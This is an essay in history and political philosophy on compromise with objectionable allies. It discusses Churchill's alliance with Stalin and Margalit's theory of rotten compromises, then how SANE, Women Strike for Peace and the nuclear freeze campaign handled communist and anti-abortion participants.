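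The ban on a separate peace addressed each side's fear that the other would stop fighting. On 24 June, a speaker in the House of Lords warned that the war in Russia might be short and leave Germany stronger than before, with new supplies of oil (Hansard, 1941). If Britain made peace, Hitler could use his whole army against the Soviet Union. Each government needed the other to keep fighting, so the agreement did not depend on goodwill.

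The United States supplied countries at war with Germany and its allies through Lend-Lease, which did not require immediate payment. Under this programme it sent the Soviet Union roughly $11 billion worth of goods, including about 400,000 trucks and jeeps as well as aircraft, tanks and food. In the *Lend-Lease Agreement* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History), signed in June 1942, the two governments also agreed to hold talks about their economic aims. More than twenty million Soviet citizens died in the war, by far the greatest losses of the three allies.

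The UK Government's *Treaty for an Alliance in the War Against Hitlerite Germany* (1942) went much further than the 96-word agreement it replaced. Its first part renewed the wartime promises and was to lapse when peace came. In the second part, which was to last twenty years, the two governments promised "close and friendly collaboration" after the war and agreed not to seek territory for themselves or interfere in the internal affairs of other states. The treaty turned an alliance with a narrow objective into a partnership in running postwar Europe, and the promises Stalin broke were those about postwar Europe.

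### What the alliance cost other people

Britain had gone to war in 1939 over the invasion of Poland, yet Poles suffered much of the harm the alliance caused. In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police had shot about 22,000 Polish officers, policemen and other prisoners, more than 4,000 of them in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. In April 1943 the Germans announced that they had found the graves. When the Polish government in exile asked the Red Cross to investigate, Stalin accused it of helping Hitler and broke off relations. The British ambassador to that government, Owen O'Malley, reported to London that the Soviets were very probably guilty. Churchill sent the report to President Roosevelt. Although Churchill had promised in 1941 to retract none of his criticism of communism, he helped hide Soviet responsibility for the massacre, and both governments kept quiet in public.

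Poland also lost territory. On 30 July 1941 Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, gave the Polish prime minister a note, printed in Papers Past's *Soviet & Poland*, saying that Britain would not recognise any territorial changes made since August 1939. At Yalta in Crimea in February 1945, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed with Stalin on an eastern frontier for Poland close to the Curzon Line, a border British diplomats had proposed after the First World War. This frontier left the Soviet Union with most of what it had seized in 1939. In a hostile account in *Appeasement at Yalta* (2012), the journalist W. H. Chamberlin called this a ratification of "the spoils of his pact with Hitler". The Soviet side pointed out that most people east of the line were Ukrainians or Belarusians. Poland received German land in the west, but nobody consulted the inhabitants of either region.

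The three leaders also agreed at Yalta to send home one another's citizens. British and American forces handed more than two million people to the Soviet authorities, mostly in May and June 1945, though the returns went on until 1947. Some had collaborated with the Nazis, but according to The New York Review of Books most were soldiers whom the Germans had captured, and some had never been Soviet citizens. Many of the two million probably wanted to go home. Others went under armed guard to execution or labour camps. The British government took nearly thirty years to admit publicly what it had done.

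### Margalit's theory of compromise

Margalit, an Israeli philosopher and co-founder of the Peace Now movement, approves of the alliance with Stalin but condemns the return of the prisoners. He bases both judgments on a theory he presented in his lectures, *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit 2005), and later expanded into a book.

Margalit begins by defining compromise. In a thin sense, which he calls anemic, any deal that benefits both sides counts as a compromise. In Genesis, Abraham buys a burial plot from Ephron for 400 silver shekels. If the plot is worth 450 shekels to Abraham and 200 to Ephron, both gain from any price in between, and at 400 Ephron gets 200 of the 250 shekels at stake and Abraham gets 50. In the fuller sense that interests Margalit, which he calls sanguine, both sides make concessions and end up fairly near the middle, here 325. In the clearest cases, they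 also break a deadlock in which each believed it could win everything. Neither coerces the other, and by meeting halfway each recognises the other's point of view as legitimate.

Most political compromises are good in Margalit's view, and people should often accept some injustice for the sake of peace. He excludes only a small class of rotten compromises, which establish or maintain a political order with systematic cruelty and humiliation as permanent features. The victims usually have no part in the negotiations. By cruelty he means wilfully causing pain and distress, and by humiliation he means treating human beings as if they were not human. He singles out this combination because he thinks morality is about how people should treat each other simply as human beings, so a regime that denies some people's humanity attacks the basis of morality. He calls this radical evil. Margalit (2009)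 warned in a talk on the book, *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, against agreeing to such a regime "even passively".

A single bad clause does not always make an agreement rotten. Margalit compares some clauses to a fly in the ointment, which spoils it a little, and others to a cockroach in the soup, which makes all of it inedible. The Versailles treaty's clause blaming Germany for the First World War was a fly. In 2009 he called the US Constitution's acceptance of slavery a cockroach.

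He had been less certain four years earlier. In the lectures, his verdict on the Constitution depended on whether its framers could believe in good faith that the union would help to end slavery, and he thought the union probably had undermined it. But he added that relief must come within a generation, since nobody may sacrifice the lives of people now alive for the benefit of their descendants. By this test, the hope that Stalin's empire would eventually mellow could not have justified the Yalta agreement, because Soviet domination of Poland lasted more than forty years after it.

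### Why Munich was rotten and the alliance was not

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed with Hitler and Mussolini to give Germany the Sudetenland, a strip of Czechoslovakia where ethnic Germans lived. Hitler promised to demand no more territory in Europe, but in March 1939 his army seized the rest of the country. Churchill described the bargain as a robbery at pistol point. Margalit replies that the country under threat, Czechoslovakia, was not a party to the agreement. He accepts that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, sincerely believed he was making a compromise.

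Margalit considers the Munich Agreement rotten because Hitler was the other party, not because of its terms. He imagines Walther Rathenau, the respected foreign minister of democratic Germany in the early 1920s, asking for the same territory so that three million Germans could govern themselves. One might reject that argument because Czechoslovakia would lose its defences, but it would be a moral argument. Margalit does not find Chamberlain's wish for peace shameful, and he regards Chamberlain's trust in a habitual liar as an error of judgement. But he thinks that by 1938 anyone should have been able to see that Nazism denied people's shared humanity.

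Margalit therefore has to explain why Churchill could ally with Stalin, who had killed more people than Hitler had. He admits that, by ordinary standards, Stalin's regime was the worse of the two in the 1930s, and that supporters of the Popular Front who called it the lesser evil were mistaken. But he thinks they sensed something true, which is that Stalinism still aimed at a classless society for all of humanity, whereas Nazism divided humanity permanently into races and excluded some of them from moral concern. According to the New York Review of Books, he compares Stalin with Torquemada, the Spanish inquisitor, who also kept a perverse belief in shared humanity while he tortured people.

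### Do Hitler and Stalin differ in the way he needs?

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books agrees that the Holocaust was a unique crime and that Churchill chose rightly, but thinks Churchill was choosing between two radical evils. Lenin spoke of cleaning Russia of "vermin", among whom he included the rich, and in August 1918 he ordered the public hanging of at least a hundred better-off peasants. He believed that such people belonged to a stage of history that was over, and in the reviewer's opinion he denied them any moral standing by doing so, even though he did not define them by race.

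This objection is more serious for the theory than the reviewer suggests. If the Munich agreement was rotten because one signatory was radically evil, and the Soviet regime was also radically evil, then the agreement of July 1941 was rotten for the same reason.

Commonweal asks whether it is really so much worse to kill an innocent Jew because Jews don't count than to kill an innocent bourgeois because he stands in the way of the revolution. In The National's *Let's not make a deal*, the political theorist David Runciman argues that Margalit puts too much weight on intentions, since even the cruellest rulers can claim to have meant well. Runciman prefers to distinguish the two dictators on practical grounds, because Hitler accepted no limits on his will, so no bargain with him could last, while Stalin was cruel but possible to deal with. This fits a January 1939 survey, cited by Margalit,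 in which 83% of Americans said they would want the Soviet Union to win a war with Germany. Runciman doubts that moral admiration explains the result, because anti-Semitism was almost certainly more widespread in the United States than sympathy for communism.

Runciman's distinction also needs care, because Stalin's usefulness depended on his situation. He had broken agreements before, but he kept his agreement not to make a separate peace while German armies were trying to destroy his state. When his interests changed, his promises about Poland proved much less reliable. A partner's reliability on a shared, narrow objective is poor evidence of how he will behave once he no longer needs help.

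The terms of the two agreements may distinguish them better than the character of the partners does. At Munich, Britain and France gave away a third country's land and fortifications, while in July 1941 Britain gave away nothing that belonged to anyone else. But the 1941 agreement helped keep Stalin in power, and Margalit forbids agreements that "maintain" inhuman regimes. Commonweal notes this difficulty and suggests that his rule must really be to make no agreement with an inhuman regime unless the agreement helps to fight a worse one. That rule permits the alliance but requires the comparison of evils that Margalit had hoped to avoid.

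### "Come what may" and supreme emergency

In 2009 Margalit said that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may". The Key Reporter's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* stresses that this is a bold claim, because it implies that even preventing another world war could not justify Munich. Yet at the end of his first lecture in 2005, Margalit had called the phrase an overstatement and allowed a rotten compromise if and only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation.

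The exception changes the verdict on Munich more than he acknowledges. The agreement would have qualified if it had prevented the war and the Holocaust. It does not qualify because it prevented neither and Chamberlain had no good grounds to expect it to. The objection to Munich is therefore partly about results, and the identity of the partner matters as evidence of what those results would be.

The exception is also oddly narrow. An accidental nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without anyone intending to be cruel or treating anyone as less than human. On a literal reading, Margalit would forbid a rotten bargain with a dictator even to prevent that. He could answer that the survivors would live among terrible cruelties, but nearly every disaster leads to some cruelty, so the exception would then cover almost any disaster. When someone at the 2009 talk asked him about deals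 with oppressive states that have nuclear weapons, he said the answer "may be yes" if their weapons amounted to coercion, but admitted he had no general recipe. His reply deals only with a threat from the partner, and in 1941 the threat came from somebody else.

Michael Walzer, whose account of dirty hands treats some wrongs as both necessary and blameworthy, permits more, but for a shorter time. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he uses Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for an imminent danger that threatens the survival of a political community and everything it values. Its leaders may then break even the rule against killing innocent people, if nothing else will work. Walzer's example is the British bombing of German cities when Britain had few other means of fighting. In *Compromise*, the theologian Nigel Biggar rejects this because he thinks it lets leaders set aside every moral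 limit once the threat is bad enough. He holds that intentional terror bombing was wrong even against Hitler.

An alliance with Stalin needs much less justification than bombing families in their homes, so anyone who accepts Walzer's argument can easily accept the agreement of 1941. But the argument applies only while the danger lasts. Walzer thinks the emergency ended well before the heaviest raids, once Soviet and American strength had made a German victory unlikely, so the alliance itself helped to end it. By the time of Yalta the Red Army was approaching Berlin, and most of the transfers of prisoners took place after Germany had surrendered. Walzer's test therefore does not justify the transfers, and one can use it to reach Margalit's conclusion without having to decide whether Stalin was radically evil.

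### Could the allies have refused the rest?

Defenders of the forced returns argued that the alliance required them. Eden said that Britain had to cooperate to get its own prisoners back and to stay on good terms with Moscow. About 25,000 British and American prisoners of war were in territory the Red Army had taken. Margalit answers that there is "not a shred of evidence" that insisting on voluntary return would have ended the alliance, or that the Soviets had threatened to keep Western prisoners. He judges that the government acted out of convenience. Eden also did not want permanent responsibility for people who refused to leave.

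Biggar is more forgiving. He argues that the Western allies had only a secondary responsibility for Soviet citizens, and that Stalin carries most of the blame for what happened to them. He adds that the returnees had fought for the Nazis, that Britain executed its own traitors, and that officials could suspect but not know what awaited the returnees. If most of the returnees were ordinary captured soldiers, the point about treason applies to only some of them. Officials also could not plead uncertainty for long. By the summer of 1945 some prisoners were killing themselves to avoid the journey, and the transfers continued for two more years. The British and American contribution was large by Lepora and Goodin's measures of complicity, because British and American soldiers put people onto the trains and nobody else could have done it.

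The allies could not have driven the Germans out of eastern Europe without Soviet rule there. The Red Army was in Poland because it had driven the Germans out, with the help of American trucks. Margalit concedes that Churchill and Roosevelt could do very little about Soviet rule at Yalta, and that the agreement promised the liberated peoples a free choice of government. He still condemns the agreement because it approved Stalin's control. Biggar replies that accepting what one is powerless to stop is not a bad compromise. W. Averell Harriman and Charles Bohlen, American diplomats who had been at Yalta, maintained years later that the only thing wrong with the agreement was that the Soviets had not kept it. *Appeasement at Yalta* treats this defence with scorn.

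Britain and the United States had limited power to change the outcome in Poland. In May 1945 Churchill asked his military chiefs whether British and American troops, with remnants of the German army, could push the Soviets back and win a fair deal for Poland. The planners soon rejected the idea as unfeasible. If the Western leaders had refused to sign at Yalta, the Red Army would still have been in Poland, and the Americans might have lost the Soviet help they wanted against Japan.

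No one had to vouch for Stalin just because they could not free Poland. Yet Churchill told the Commons after Yalta that he knew of no government that kept its obligations more faithfully than the Soviet one. Runciman, in The National, reports Margalit's charge that Eden had deceived himself. Eden had distrusted everything Hitler said at the time of Munich, but at Yalta he believed he could do business with Stalin because Stalin was prudent. Churchill made his request to his military chiefs less than three months after his speech, so either he had not meant what he told Parliament or he had quickly changed his mind.

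Public opinion made such praise easy to give. In *Max's Lecture on Finest Years* (2011), the historian Max Hastings describes a deep class divide over the alliance and says that most of the public became "almost obsessively enthusiastic about the Russians". Much of that feeling was understandable gratitude to people who were dying in enormous numbers. Leaders could have honoured the Soviet soldiers while saying less about Stalin's good faith. This might have annoyed Stalin, but he needed to keep the war against Germany going as much as they did.

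## American test-ban campaigners and communists, 1957–1963

Within a few years of Yalta, the Soviet Union had become the main adversary of the United States, and Americans who campaigned against nuclear weapons had to decide whether to work with communists at home. SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, barred communists from membership in 1960. Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, also wanted a test-ban treaty but refused to ask its supporters about their politics. In 1963 the American, Soviet and British governments agreed to stop most nuclear tests.

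### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 a committee of the communist-led World Peace Congress met in Stockholm and launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition against atomic weapons. Many people who disliked Stalin could have agreed with all of its demands. As Falzone (2012) summarises it, the petition demanded "unconditional prohibition of the atomic weapon", strict international control to enforce the ban, and that whichever government used the weapon first be treated as a war criminal.

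The terms also suited the Soviet government, which had tested its first atomic bomb the year before. Nathan Glazer (1961), in *The Peace Movement in America, 1961*, wrote that as long as the Soviet Union was behind in atomic weapons, it gained from any movement that denounced them. He thought morality and good sense supported the demand too, but that this was "accidental". Three months after the appeal, communist North Korea invaded the South. Congressional investigators repeatedly cited this sequence as evidence that communists talked about peace to weaken countries they meant to attack.

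The Peace Information Center in New York, chaired by the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, circulated the appeal in the United States. The government prosecuted Du Bois and his colleagues for failing to register as agents of a foreign power. The prosecution failed, but the Center had already closed. Anyone who later called for limits on nuclear weapons could expect to be asked who was behind the request.

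These questions were sometimes fair. A person who signed the appeal on a doorstep might not have known that the Soviet government supported it, whereas someone who joins an open alliance knows who the partner is. Older socialists also remembered the Popular Front of the 1930s, whose communist members had changed their policy when Moscow did.

### SANE and Henry Abrams

SANE grew out of a meeting of 27 people in New York in June 1957. According to the NYC Nuclear Archive, Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, called the meeting, and the group decided to focus on a test ban. Its early advertisements warned that fallout from tests was contaminating food and would harm unborn children. By the summer of 1958, SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 supporters, according to the encyclopedia article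 *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. It relied on respectable backers, and Time's *How Sane the SANE?* was sceptical about the campaign but remarked on its "well-heeled and influential supporters".

On 19 May 1960 SANE held a rally at Madison Square Garden in New York. The speakers included the 1936 Republican presidential candidate Alf Landon, the union leader Walter Reuther and the socialist Norman Thomas. The NYC Nuclear Archive puts the attendance at 17,000, while *Biggest peace rally in decade in New York* (Light, 1960), a report for a left-wing weekly, put it at nearly 20,000. Afterwards about 5,000 people marched to the United Nations.

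Six days before the rally, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, had called one of its organisers, Henry Abrams, to testify before the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee about allegations that communists had planned the event. The subcommittee published the hearing as *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960). Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist. Cousins then asked him the same question and suspended him when he would not answer. SANE expelled him the following January.

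Dodd publicly attacked SANE right after the rally. Glazer reports that Dodd quoted Cousins as saying he would be happy to help the subcommittee get rid of communists in the organisation, which SANE denied. SANE replied that it resented Congress's intrusion and could protect its own principles. Its board then adopted measures to remove communists, which was much of what Dodd had wanted.

The board required the New York groups, which had belonged to a regional committee, to apply for charters from the national organisation. The charter said that people would "not be welcome as members" if party discipline or political allegiance kept them from judging totalitarian countries by the same standards as others. The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland* quotes Cousins as saying that the rule covered "not only communists but anyone not free to apply the same standards". On paper, the rule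 was about independence, so it could admit a former communist who criticised Soviet tests and would exclude someone who had never joined the party but excused everything Moscow did.

### What the rule cost SANE

Glazer estimated that about 25 of some 50 local groups in New York had refused or would refuse to apply for charters. If SANE still had roughly 130 chapters, it lost about a fifth of them. Some of the departing groups joined the Conference of Greater New York Peace Groups, a new organisation that Abrams led.

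Three people resigned from SANE's national boards and sponsoring committees, including Linus Pauling and Robert Gilmore of the American Friends Service Committee. Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was probably the best-known scientist campaigning against tests. He had addressed a SANE meeting at Carnegie Hall the autumn before he resigned, and in May 1961 he spoke there for Abrams's new organisation.

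A. J. Muste, a leading American pacifist, criticised SANE's board in the magazine *Liberation*. Like the board, he opposed a united front with communists, but he was bitter that some of SANE's leaders had been willing to meet a member of Dodd's staff. Many pacifists regarded Dodd as an enemy of their movement, yet SANE had cooperated with him to that extent while refusing to work with communists. Muste thought that stating a clear position and working for it would keep most communists away, and that any who joined might be changed by working with people who disagreed with them. Many students agreed with him, and Falzone reports that some campaigners left for more radical groups such as the Student Peace Union.

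SANE's rule did not stop the attacks either. Some months after the national committee ended the old New York charters, Senator James Eastland of Mississippi, the Senate subcommittee's chairman, issued new charges based on secret testimony from 24 witnesses. Nine of them had chaired local SANE groups in New York and refused to answer questions about communist membership. The historian H. Stuart Hughes, one of SANE's sponsors, told The Harvard Crimson that the senators wanted "to discredit the whole peace and disarmament movement by linking it to communism". If he was right, SANE could have satisfied the senators only by giving up its campaign.

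The nine chairmen who refused to answer are also evidence that the board had reason to worry. Their refusal did not prove that they were communists, but if they were, they made up almost a fifth of the chairmen in New York. SANE lost nearly three groups for every chairman who refused, and most members of those groups were probably not communists. The rule seems to have had less effect outside New York. In October 1960, after the rule but before the New York charters ended, about 5,000 people attended a SANE rally in Boston, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gov. Williams Keynotes Rally for Peace* (1960).

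### Women Strike for Peace

Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961. Its founder, Dagmar Wilson, an artist in Washington, had suggested that women leave their homes and jobs for a day to demonstrate against the arms race. Wilson said they had demonstrated in 60 cities. A student paper published by National History Day (2023) puts the number of women at 50,000, an average of more than 800 per city. That may be too high, since newspapers counted about 2,000 at the United Nations in New York, the country's largest city.

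Women Strike for Peace had no formal members, president or headquarters. Local groups chose their own names and suggested actions to one another, and each city decided whether to take part. The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson* says that Wilson considered communism a "stuffy old doctrine" but refused to exclude anyone for holding it. By then SANE, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People all had rules against communists.

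In December 1962 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated communist influence in American life, questioned 13 women and three men over three days. Infinite Women reports that nearly 100 other women asked to testify, declaring that if Wilson was a communist, "so am I". Many supporters came to the hearings, some with babies. Freeman (1962) defended the women in *U.S. 'Witch Hunters' Persecute Women*, a dispatch for the Soviet news agency TASS that probably did not help them with the subcommittee.

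*Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963) is the House Committee on Un-American Activities' record of the hearings. Clyde Doyle, the Democrat who chaired them, quoted January 1961 instructions from Gus Hall, the leader of the American Communist Party, telling members to support existing peace groups and recognise the need for new ones. Doyle also cited communist writers who held that wars would end only when capitalism did. He concluded that communists did not want peace as other people understood it, though he said that most people in the infiltrated groups might be perfectly loyal. Communists could reply that even if they believed capitalism caused wars, they had no reason to welcome a nuclear war, which would kill them too.

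Ten of the 13 women invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination when the subcommittee's lawyer asked if they were Communist Party members. Their refusals are weak evidence of membership, because a witness who answered one such question could lose the right to refuse the next, including questions about friends. Lyla Hoffman said she had not been a member for more than five years, but would not say whether she had formally resigned. The subcommittee told Wilson that it had no evidence that she was a communist or a communist sympathizer.

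The lawyer, Alfred Nittle, asked Wilson whether she would knowingly let a communist lead the movement. She answered that she had no way of controlling who joined the women's efforts and did "not desire to control" it, and that unless everyone in the world joined them, "then God help us". Nittle asked whether she would also welcome Nazis or fascists. The official stenographer recorded her as saying that she did not think the women could get them, but reporters in the room and the committee itself remembered her saying, "If only we could get them on our side". Finally, Nittle asked whether she planned to do nothing to keep communists out of leading positions or remove them. She answered "Certainly not", confirming that she would take no action.

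If Wilson gave the disputed answer as the reporters heard it, she was willing to accept help against nuclear war from any group whose views she rejected, including one she presumably found much worse than the communists. However, she was speaking of people who would give up fighting in order to have peace, and she probably did not expect many Nazis to join.

### Arguments for and against exclusion

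Glazer, who was active in another peace group, defended SANE's rule. He believed that very few people joined on the party's orders. He worried mainly about a larger number who had left the party or never belonged to it, but who regarded the Soviet Union and similar dictatorships as superior societies. He thought they set the tone in some local groups and repelled the experts and ordinary voters whom a disarmament campaign needed. He also expected the few real communists to be "destructive and demoralizing" in any organisation they could not control.

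His argument is that the movement should be honest about its aims and protect itself from capture. A group that says it opposes all nuclear tests misleads the public if many of its active members object only to American ones, and opponents who discover those members can dismiss everything the group says. David Riesman, a sociologist who supported SANE, said that communists had no part in its management but were hard to keep out of the local legwork. Volunteers who do such work can influence a campaign without holding office.

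Opponents of the rule thought people should be judged by the help they gave. In their view, a woman who carried a placard against fallout did no harm by having signed a communist candidate's nominating petition in 1946, a fact the House subcommittee raised against several witnesses. People change their minds, and an organisation that investigates its members has to rely on rumours, informers or the members' own silence. Someone publicly named as a communist could also lose their job. Some campaigners therefore saw even a carefully worded rule as helping the investigators.

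They also did not want opponents to decide who could belong. Dodd's inquiry had led SANE to disown Abrams, an organiser, days before its biggest rally. If that did not satisfy the senators, they could name someone else, and SANE would again have to choose between losing a volunteer and defending a suspect. EBSCO's reference article calls Cousins's response "confused" and says it compromised SANE's early success. Wilson's questioners had less to demand, because she had already said she would remove no one.

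Inclusion also had drawbacks. Glazer observed that some liberals had come to treat any criticism of communism as a concession to Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was notorious for accusing people of disloyalty. A movement that would not criticise the Soviet government for fear of sounding like McCarthy would be dishonest in a different way. But a movement can criticise dictatorships without screening its members. Glazer agreed with Muste that telling the truth about communism kept communists out more effectively than elaborate rules, though he thought rules might also be necessary.

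The subcommittee also wanted to know whether communists had captured the movement. Nittle pointed out that the New York women handled its international contacts and had planned the trip of 51 delegates to a disarmament conference in Geneva, which Wilson said was "New York's baby". This shows that New York had influence, but not that anyone had changed the movement's aim. A loose network is hard to capture in the usual way, because taking over one office does not give control over women in other cities. But the movement also had no membership that could vote the New York women out if they had misused their influence.

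### Excluding persons and excluding organisations

Neither group had an alliance with the American Communist Party. They disagreed about individual people who belonged to it, had once belonged, or shared its opinions. A peace group can refuse to sign statements, hold events or share money with an organisation but still let its members join, or do the reverse.

A disarmament group could judge the American Communist Party by its public programme and record, and that record gave the group good reason to refuse an alliance. The party followed Moscow's direction, so its promise to oppose nuclear tests was only as reliable as Soviet policy, and its leaders could not credibly promise to criticise Soviet tests. The group could refuse to sign a joint statement with the party without investigating the beliefs of individual volunteers.

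Party members who join on instructions are a harder case, because the party then has an undeclared presence in the group. White's account of alliance requires openness and separate identities, and secret members offer neither. Gus Hall's instructions make it reasonable to think that some people did join in this way, but they do not show who those people were or whether they ever acted against the wishes of their fellow campaigners.

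A group could deal with this by making rules about conduct. It could forbid members to meet secretly beforehand to decide how to vote, require officers to disclose their political ties, and expect its spokespeople to condemn tests by any government. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, a member who had marched against American tests but defended the Soviet ones would have shown a lack of independence, regardless of party membership. SANE's clause was close to such a rule, but the board enforced it in New York by making whole groups reapply. Members with no communist ties could therefore lose their chapter because fellow members objected to the procedure.

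Muste refused to ally with the party but was willing to work with individual communists. Women Strike for Peace went further. Wilson said that the movement was in contact with the Women's International Democratic Federation, which the House committee considered a Soviet front, and that she had helped decide to send representatives and observers to a disarmament congress in Moscow in July 1962. Fairness to individual members does not justify such contacts, but the women could defend them by arguing that a test ban needed Soviet consent, so campaigners had reason to talk to people in the Soviet Union, including officials.

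Cousins accepted this too. In December 1962, the month of the House hearings, Cousins, who had suspended Abrams, was in Moscow talking to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. The meeting was consistent with SANE's rule, which kept communists out of the organisation but did not require its leaders to avoid them altogether. Cousins could deal openly with the Soviet government without admitting its supporters to SANE.

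### The treaty of 1963

Cousins saw Khrushchev again in April 1963. On both visits he acted as an unofficial messenger while the official talks were stuck on how to detect underground tests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow that August, avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds.

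Cousins's visits were the most direct contribution by a member of either group. It is hard to say how much SANE's rule helped make them possible. Without the rule, President Kennedy might have been slower to trust a messenger whose organisation senators accused of harbouring communists, but the accusations continued after it was adopted anyway. Cousins also edited a national magazine, which gave him contacts he would have had without SANE.

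Women Strike for Peace worked mainly by making opposition to tests visible. In January 1962 nearly 1,500 women travelled by train from New York to picket the White House, and a month later the movement protested against Kennedy's decision to follow the Soviet Union in resuming tests. Before that autumn's elections, its supporters questioned candidates about disarmament. According to EBSCO, the treaty defused public anxiety about fallout. Both groups had helped create that anxiety, so they probably gave Kennedy another reason to want an agreement.

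Glazer gave public campaigns less credit. In April 1961, before the women's first strike, he wrote that the government had begun to take disarmament seriously because of its scientific advisers, and that public opinion had contributed almost nothing. He did think public opinion could block a treaty in the Senate, and that a peace movement would be most useful in preventing that. If he was right, the groups could have influenced the ratification vote as well as the negotiations. But the treaty passed with 14 votes to spare, so it might have passed without either group's help. In May 1963 Dodd, who had earlier investigated SANE, joined Senator Hubert Humphrey in sponsoring a resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and under water, which SANE was also working for.

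Both groups campaigned for the same treaty, so its success does not show which membership rule was better. They also faced investigators at different times. Dodd surprised SANE in 1960, six days before an event in which it had invested heavily. The women had two and a half years to learn from SANE's experience, and by December 1962 congressmen risked looking foolish when they questioned mothers about peace. Doyle ended by thanking Wilson and complimenting her leadership.

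Each rule also suited the group that chose it. SANE wanted to persuade officials and experts through famous supporters, who were more likely to leave if they heard that communists belonged, and it could enforce its rule by withdrawing charters. Wilson's network depended on women starting local actions without permission, and it had no membership list to purge. Each group might have done worse with the other's rule in 1960 or 1961.

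The groups may also have helped each other. Officials who found Women Strike for Peace too radical could turn to SANE, and campaigners who disliked SANE's ban on communists had another group to join. If every peace group had excluded communists, the 1961 strike might have been weaker. If none had, Kennedy might have found it harder to use Cousins as a messenger.

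## Catholics in the campaign for a nuclear freeze, 1979–1984

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left the United States and the Soviet Union free to test nuclear weapons underground and to build as many as they liked. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Within three years most Americans told pollsters they supported this "nuclear freeze". Catholics who joined the campaign often marched beside people who campaigned for abortion rights. The Catholic Church regards abortion as killing, and many of the abortion-rights campaigners saw the church as a threat to women's freedom.

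### A single demand

The historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that in mid-1979 Forsberg wanted peace groups to unite behind a freeze and a policy of non-intervention abroad. By December, when she spoke to Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear coalition, she had dropped non-intervention. The coalition's main backers were already asking the United States to unilaterally stop making nuclear weapons. She told them that if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, "the great majority of the American people" would agree with them.

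She told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". The publisher Macmillan traces her even-handedness to a job as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that test-ban talks between the superpowers had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Russians would accept only three, and she wondered why they had not settled on five.

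Groups could support the freeze without changing their other views. Pacifists who wanted their own country to disarm first could treat it as a step in that direction. Voters who distrusted the Soviet Union could accept it because it kept the two arsenals roughly equal. In Sunstein's terms, supporters agreed on a particular practice, without having to agree about American policy in Central America or abortion.

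Forsberg's allies still had to make concessions. The unilateralists campaigned for less than they wanted, and opponents of intervention gave up a demand that Forsberg had thought important. To look respectable, the organisers also turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis, although the first coordinator, Randy Kehler, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War.

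### The votes of 1982 and 1983

Voters first considered the freeze in November 1980, when 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts approved it. Forsberg pointed out in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that some places voted for both Ronald Reagan and the freeze. A campaign that had also called for an end to American intervention abroad would probably have had more trouble winning in those places.

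In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. That autumn it was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it. Wittner lists the Roman Catholic Church, the AFL-CIO union federation and the Young Women's Christian Association among its supporters.

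President Reagan said in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped start the freeze campaign, citing two *Reader's Digest* articles. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed or manipulated the campaign. SANE had barred communists in 1960 partly to escape such charges. The freeze campaign faced them even though its proposal would have bound the Soviet Union too.

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election, and his government never negotiated a freeze with the Soviet Union.

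### Prolifers for Survival

Juli Loesch was a Catholic pacifist who opposed abortion. *The Adventures of Prolifers for Survival* (Crossed, 2015) describes how she telephoned Mobilization for Survival to ask about a large demonstration in the spring of 1980 and received a packet of literature. It included leaflets in which abortion-rights organisations argued that radiation from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had created a need for more abortions, free and on demand.

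Loesch was trying to fill a bus with abortion opponents for the demonstration, and she expected them to stay at home if it appeared to demand abortion rights. She also thought it incoherent to condemn the nuclear industry for endangering babies and then propose to abort them. When she rang to complain, the person who answered asked which group she represented. She represented none, so she made up the name Prolifers for Survival and then had to organise the group.

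Mobilization for Survival had about 350 member groups. They paid a small fee and accepted four principles: nuclear disarmament, a ban on nuclear power, an end to the arms race, and meeting human needs. Loesch's group could accept all four. But "human needs" was vague enough that one member could think it included abortion and another that it included protecting the unborn. Forsberg's proposal left much less room for such disagreement.

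The Boston chapter, the coalition's largest and most active, threatened to leave if Prolifers for Survival joined, and sent out a letter calling all opponents of abortion "racist, classist, misogynist anti-choice reactionaries". Other chapters wrote in favour of tolerance, and the seven staff members split almost evenly. One of them, a young Quaker named Stephen Zunes, tried to mediate. He recalled that the coalition already put up with the Communist Party, which made excuses for Soviet nuclear weapons, and with Jewish groups that supported the Israeli occupation. Loesch thought it strange that a coalition for the survival of the planet would put excluding her ahead of that aim.

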